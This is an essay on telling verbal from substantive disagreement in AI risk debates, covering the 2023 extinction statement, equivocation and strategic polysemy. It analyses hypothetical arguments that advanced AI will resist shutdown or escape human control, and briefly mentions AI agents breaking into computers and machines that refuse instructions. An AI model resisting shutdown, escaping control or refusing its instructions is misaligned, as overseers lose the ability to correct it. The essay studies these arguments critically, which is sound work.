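Regulators can sometimes avoid an argument about "AGI" by naming the harms they want to prevent. Usually, though, someone still has to judge whether people disagree about more than a word, and that judgement can go wrong. People may dismiss a real disagreement as verbal, or trust an agreement that is only verbal. They may miss a change in a word's meaning halfway through an argument, or keep clarifying terms when they should be making a decision.

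### Dismissing a dispute that is only partly verbal

Cohnitz observes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. That makes the diagnosis tempting to anyone who wants an argument to stop. Chalmers notes that almost every philosophical dispute has been called verbal at some point. He thinks verbal disputes are common in debates about free will, knowledge and justice, but that each of these debates also has substantive elements.

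The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's case against existential risk from AI is easy to dismiss in this way. Koçak and colleagues break it into separate premises. One premise defines claims without testable hypotheses as religious speculation, not science. Another is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Andreessen concludes that worries about AI destroying humanity are not a legitimate scientific concern.

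Andreessen and his opponents disagree about how much proof people need before acting against a danger like human extinction, but a bystander might say they are only arguing about the word "scientific". A claim could be scientific₁, meaning that people can test it now, or scientific₂, meaning that it rests on reasons other people can examine. Andreessen and a pessimist could agree that a forecast of extinction is not scientific₁, since nobody can safely run the test. The pessimist would still want governments to restrict the most capable systems, which Andreessen opposes. Koçak and colleagues classify Andreessen's premise about proof as a value judgement, so a better definition of "science" won't settle the dispute.

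Before calling a dispute verbal, it helps to ask what each side would do if they used a separate term for each meaning of the disputed word. If they would do different things, the dispute was at most partly verbal, unless a rule ties the action to the word itself, as when a state taxes "sandwiches". The question can also miss a disagreement, because two people may support the same policy for incompatible reasons and disagree about it once circumstances change. Asking for their reasons as well as their recommendations reduces that risk.

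### Agreements that are only verbal

In a verbal agreement, people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. This is harder to notice than a verbal dispute, because people who think they agree have no reason to check whether they mean the same thing.

In May 2023, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a 22-word statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. They declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

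"Extinction" is a fairly clear word, and clearer than much of the vocabulary in this debate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that an article by Yoshua Bengio, one of the signatories, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. "A global priority" is much less clear. A signatory could have meant any of the following:

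- Experts and governments should discuss the risk openly. The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* presents opening up discussion as one of its aims.
- Governments should put as much work into it as they have put into preventing nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called for "the same level of effort" in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.
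- Governments should license the makers of the largest models and set up an international safety agency. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already supported both.
- A careful company or country should build superintelligence before a careless one does.
- Nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe.

The last two come from *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (Tegmark, 2025). Tegmark thinks that people in both camps signed. Someone could consistently want discussion, effort and licences, but nobody can both race to build superintelligence and refuse to build it.

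Even the comparison with other risks is ambiguous. Countries have dealt with nuclear weapons largely through treaties, inspections and controls on materials, and with pandemics largely through research, monitoring and preparation. A signatory thinking of nuclear weapons might expect limits on who may build powerful AI, while one thinking of pandemics might expect more research.

None of this proves that the agreement was verbal. It was verbal only if the signatories understood "a global priority" in different ways. If they all took the phrase to mean only that the risk deserves serious attention, they did agree, though on a weak claim. The best way to find out would be to show them the list and ask what they took the phrase to mean when they signed.

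The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition. Tegmark offered it to the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies, and none signed. This is some indirect evidence that the 2023 sentence brought together people with incompatible plans, but a refusal in 2025 doesn't reveal what someone meant in 2023. People also had other reasons to refuse. An employee of a top company told Tegmark he would sign if he weren't afraid it would hurt his career. A commenter on Tegmark's post, apparently from OpenAI, thought a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. Another commenter had signed in 2023 and would have signed the 2025 statement too if it hadn't included the condition about public support.

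To catch a merely verbal agreement early, a group can ask each member to name something that the sentence they all accept commits them to and something it rules out. If members can't name anything it rules out, they haven't agreed to much.

### When a word changes meaning inside an argument

One person can also use a word in two senses within a single argument, a mistake called equivocation. Take this argument about AI:

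1. Advanced AI systems will have goals.
2. Systems that have goals will resist shutdown, because they can't achieve their goals once they are off.
3. Therefore, advanced AI systems will resist shutdown.

The conclusion follows only if "goals" means the same thing in both premises. A goal₁ is any result that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, such as winning for a chess program. A goal₂ is a result that a system pursues in any situation, planning around obstacles. The table shows whether the argument succeeds under these definitions.

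| "Goals" in premise 1 | "Goals" in premise 2 | Is premise 1 plausible? | Is premise 2 plausible? | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goals₁ | goals₁ | Yes | No, since a chess program lets anyone close it | Yes |
| goals₂ | goals₂ | Only with further evidence | Yes | Yes |
| goals₁ | goals₂ | Yes | Yes | No |

The argument sounds convincing because readers naturally take each premise in the sense that makes it plausible. That is the reading in the bottom row, on which the conclusion doesn't follow. Readers can check any argument for this fault by marking each occurrence of the suspect word with a subscript for its most plausible sense and seeing whether the subscripts match.

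If systems with goals₁ don't also have goals₂, the argument needs another premise. That premise could be that these systems will acquire goals₂ as developers train them on longer and more varied tasks, which researchers can investigate. The equivocation shows only that the argument has a gap, so the conclusion may still be true.

Müller and Cannon found a gap of this kind in what they call the standard argument for existential risk. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The other is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first premise, but only instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving given goals, in the second. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström 2021) discusses repairing the argument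 by using either the instrumental or the general sense throughout. The instrumental repair looks more promising, because a system could escape human control without being able to reflect on its goals. With the general sense, a defender would have to show that a system able to reflect on its goals might still keep any goal, however terrible.

Sceptics can equivocate too. Andreessen says people who fear AI contradict themselves by imagining a system capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could make it go wrong. This is a contradiction only if "capable" and "limited" describe the same ability. A system could be very good at breaking into computers but poor at judging what its makers would have wanted.

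Two terms that a writer treats as synonyms can cause the same trouble as one term with two senses. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* mentions a report by Hendrycks and colleagues that uses "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" without distinguishing them. A reader could easily go from "experts agree that AI poses catastrophic risks" to "experts agree that AI could wipe us out". Using subscripts to mark the senses of only one term won't reveal this shift, so both terms need them.

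### Ambiguity that serves the speaker

Equivocation is often an honest mistake, but speakers can also benefit from a word with two senses. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that this is widespread in AI. Polysemy is the ordinary tendency of words to have several related senses. They coin the term "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technical term to evoke its familiar meaning while keeping a narrow definition to retreat to. Their examples include the following:

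| Word | What the public may understand | Technical use |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Perceiving something that isn't there | False or invented output |
| Reasoning | Thinking a problem through | Producing intermediate text before an answer |
| Introspection | Examining one's own mind | Reporting facts about itself that the model did not get from its training data |
| Alignment | Moral harmony with human values | Doing well on a narrow substitute, such as a model of people's preferences |
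| Agent | Someone who deliberates and acts on intentions | A program that calls a model and software tools in a loop until it meets a stopping condition |

The best-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out steps before answering, leaves open whether the model is "actually" reasoning, but its title says that the method "Elicits Reasoning". Specialists can rely on the caveat, but journalists and investors are more likely to remember the title. LaCroix and colleagues think that funders, publishers and the media reward the more exciting sense of a word, so the word spreads. If somebody objects, a researcher can say that the word was only meant as a technical term.

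Nobody has to plan any of this. LaCroix and colleagues first describe strategic polysemy as something a speaker intends, but then explain that it can be "strategic" without a conscious intention to deceive, as long as the effects are foreseeable and institutions reward the ambiguity. The word "strategic" is itself a rather good example of strategic polysemy, because many readers will take it as an accusation of deliberate manipulation, while anyone who asks for proof will get the narrower definition. They state that definition openly, but they also argue that caveats and footnotes don't excuse researchers who use misleading words.

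Their evidence is examples from papers, company websites and headlines, plus other people's research. It shows that the words have two senses and that journalists repeat them, but not what readers come to believe, since a headline about models that "hallucinate" may mislead hardly anyone. They also cite a 2025 marketing study which found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, and suggested that companies might gain by targeting them. This gives companies a reason to keep people confused, but doesn't show that any company has done so.

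The article therefore makes a reasonable case that the ambiguity is foreseeable and profitable, but it does not measure the effect or show intent. An experiment could measure the effect by randomly assigning people to read a product description that says either "hallucinations" or "false statements", then asking what they think the product can do. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as internal emails or a company's use of the broad sense in its advertising and the narrow one in court.

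Literal language can also mislead. In an appendix of suggested replacements, LaCroix and colleagues describe a hallucination as output that diverges from the training distribution, meaning the patterns in the text a model learned from. But in the main text, they describe an invented citation as a statistically likely sequence given that distribution. The term "false statement" would have been clearer than either description.

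Critics of words like "agent" believe that they encourage exaggerated fears of superintelligence. They may be right, but a program that generates text, calls tools and repeats can break into a computer whether or not it has intentions or is called an agent. The dispute is only partly verbal, so an inflated word is not a reason to dismiss the danger. A fairer response to an inflated claim is to replace the word with the speaker's narrow definition and ask whether they still want to make the claim.

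### Definitions that carry values

A definition can favour some people's values even when nobody is exploiting an ambiguity. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call intelligence a thick concept, one that evaluates as well as describes. People who call an action intelligent are partly praising it. AGI inherits this feature, they argue, so every definition of it involves a choice about what is worth having. Their taxonomy covers these choices:

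| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | Required, as in a test of making coffee in an average American home | Not required |
| Measurement | Evaluators must be able to measure it | It can include things nobody can easily measure, such as the combined intellect of humanity |
| Process or outcome | The system must work in a humanlike way, or be conscious | Only what it can do matters |
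| Valued outcomes | Profit or paid work | A broader set of things people value |
| Social setting | Evaluators test the system alone | Evaluators test it among other agents |
| Goals | Achieving whatever goals it has | Also judging which goals are worth pursuing |
| Most important tasks | Language | Logic and mathematics |
| Generality | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Use of *g*, a factor that psychologists infer from people's correlated test scores | AI should have a similar factor | No such factor needed |

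For AI risk, the most important choice in defining intelligence is whether it includes judging goals. Developers who aim for more intelligence may build machines that never question their instructions if they define it as only the skill of achieving goals, or machines that sometimes refuse if their definition includes judging goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that which machines we want is a question of values, and people can settle it without noticing when they choose a definition.

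A definition that looks neutral may still suit some purposes better than others. Morris and colleagues, for example, proposed their levels of AGI as a common language, but the best scale for comparing models may not be the best for assessing risks. Leaving out physical tasks may not matter when comparing chatbots, but it would be a serious omission when assessing the risks from robots. Morris and colleagues also rejected a rival test, which asks a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million, partly because it might create alignment risks. So they wanted their definition to steer research away from danger as well as describe its progress.

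Not every question about AGI is a question of values. Values may influence the choice of the $100,000 test, but once people have chosen it, the bank statements will show whether a system passed. There can also be factual reasons for a choice. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge one possible reason to leave humanlike processes out of a definition: nobody yet knows whether a system needs them to do what humans do. Requiring them would treat that empirical question as settled, which a definition shouldn't do.

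In 1956 the philosopher W.B. Gallie described "essentially contested" concepts, such as democracy and art, which people may never stop arguing about. Such a concept stands for a valued achievement with several parts, and people weigh the parts differently. One person judges a democracy mainly by its elections and another by how equal its citizens are. New circumstances can change the standards in ways nobody predicted. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and all sides claim to follow the same original model. Gallie thought these disputes could be reasonable even though no argument would end them.

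"Intelligence" fits this description quite well. "AGI" fits it less well, because it is a recent label. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote Ben Goertzel's account, in which Shane Legg suggested it as a book title in 2002, although another researcher had already used it in 1997. The only plausible original model is the human mind, and LeCun denies that even the human mind is general. People can also stipulate what "AGI" means for one contract or survey without giving up anything they care about, which is much harder with "democracy".

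Anyone who proposes a neutral definition should at least say what it is useful for, and to whom. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that this openness is enough. They compare definitions of AGI to international climate reports, where developed countries supply 89% of the government reviews of the summary for policymakers. Outsiders may know which values shaped a report but lack the expertise to work out how different values would change it. They therefore want the people a technology will affect to help choose the definitions. This argument is good for definitions in a law but weaker for a scale that a laboratory uses only to track its own models.

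### Clarifying for too long

People may never agree on what intelligence is, so they will have to make some decisions without an agreed definition. Asking for a definition takes little effort and sounds careful, so it is a convenient way to put off a decision. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines a conversation in which Bob tells Alice not to eat pigs because they are conscious and can suffer. Alice replies that there is no scientific consensus on what consciousness is, and carries on eating her pork chop. She has decided to eat the pig without a definition of consciousness, and the lack of a consensus is no more a reason to eat it than to spare it.

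Clarifying a term helps with a decision only if it could change that decision. Suppose a regulator plans to approve an AI model, but thinks there is a 20% chance that a more exact definition of "catastrophic risk" would lead it to refuse. If refusing would then prevent £10 million of damage, the definition is worth £2 million on average. If each month of delay costs £1 million, the regulator should spend no more than two months on the definition. If it would approve the model under every proposed definition, it has no reason to wait.

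People who use definitions to stall tend to answer each clarification with a request for another, and can't say which answer would change their minds. The regulator can ask them directly which answer would. It can also set a deadline, adopt the best available definition for the current decision, and revise it before the next.

### When to leave a term vague

Some terms are better left vague for a while. Hendrycks told Roose that the 2023 statement was short so that it could unite experts who might disagree about specific risks and remedies. He didn't want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". He also described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. The one-sentence statement plainly contained no policy, so its vagueness deceived nobody, though a campaigner who cited the signatures in support of a particular law would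 be misusing them.

A specific demand can backfire. A 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, people have used that letter ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, including many who never wanted a pause.

Vague wording can prevent a misunderstanding. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* defends the phrase "some form of global ban or pause" on the grounds that "pause" shows the ban could be temporary and "ban" shows the pause could last indefinitely. Vagueness also makes rules harder to evade. A developer could avoid California's law by using slightly less training computation than the law's threshold, but couldn't aim just below a "material" risk in the same way. However, vague terms also make it harder for companies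 to know what the law requires. LaCroix and colleagues accept that it is normal for a science to start with inexact everyday words and make them more precise later.

The members of a coalition may resist clarifying a vague word that holds them together, because making it precise would split them. Critch calls this a conflationary alliance, in which a claim such as "consciousness is valuable" attracts more supporters the more things people mean by "consciousness". Between 2008 and 2018, Critch asked roughly thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by the word. They gave 17 different answers, ranging from introspection to being awake, and more than 80% seemed surprised by what others had said.

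The interviews are weak evidence for this. Critch took few notes, reported the answers from memory and pressed people to describe the structure of consciousness instead of offering synonyms. If consciousness is a bedrock concept, people who share the concept would have had to describe something else, and they might well have chosen different things. The idea of a conflationary alliance is still plausible without the interviews. Critch suggests that "alignment" and "safety" may be other examples.

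One commenter on Tegmark's post welcomed the 2025 statement because it would split up an alliance between people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who want to build it carefully. Another worried that asking people to choose a side would polarise them and discourage more nuanced views. Both effects are likely. The signatories of the 2023 statement could leave "a global priority" undefined while they only wanted others to take the risk seriously. But a government deciding whether to fund or forbid a company's attempt to build superintelligence can't satisfy both camps, so it will need to know which one it is listening to.
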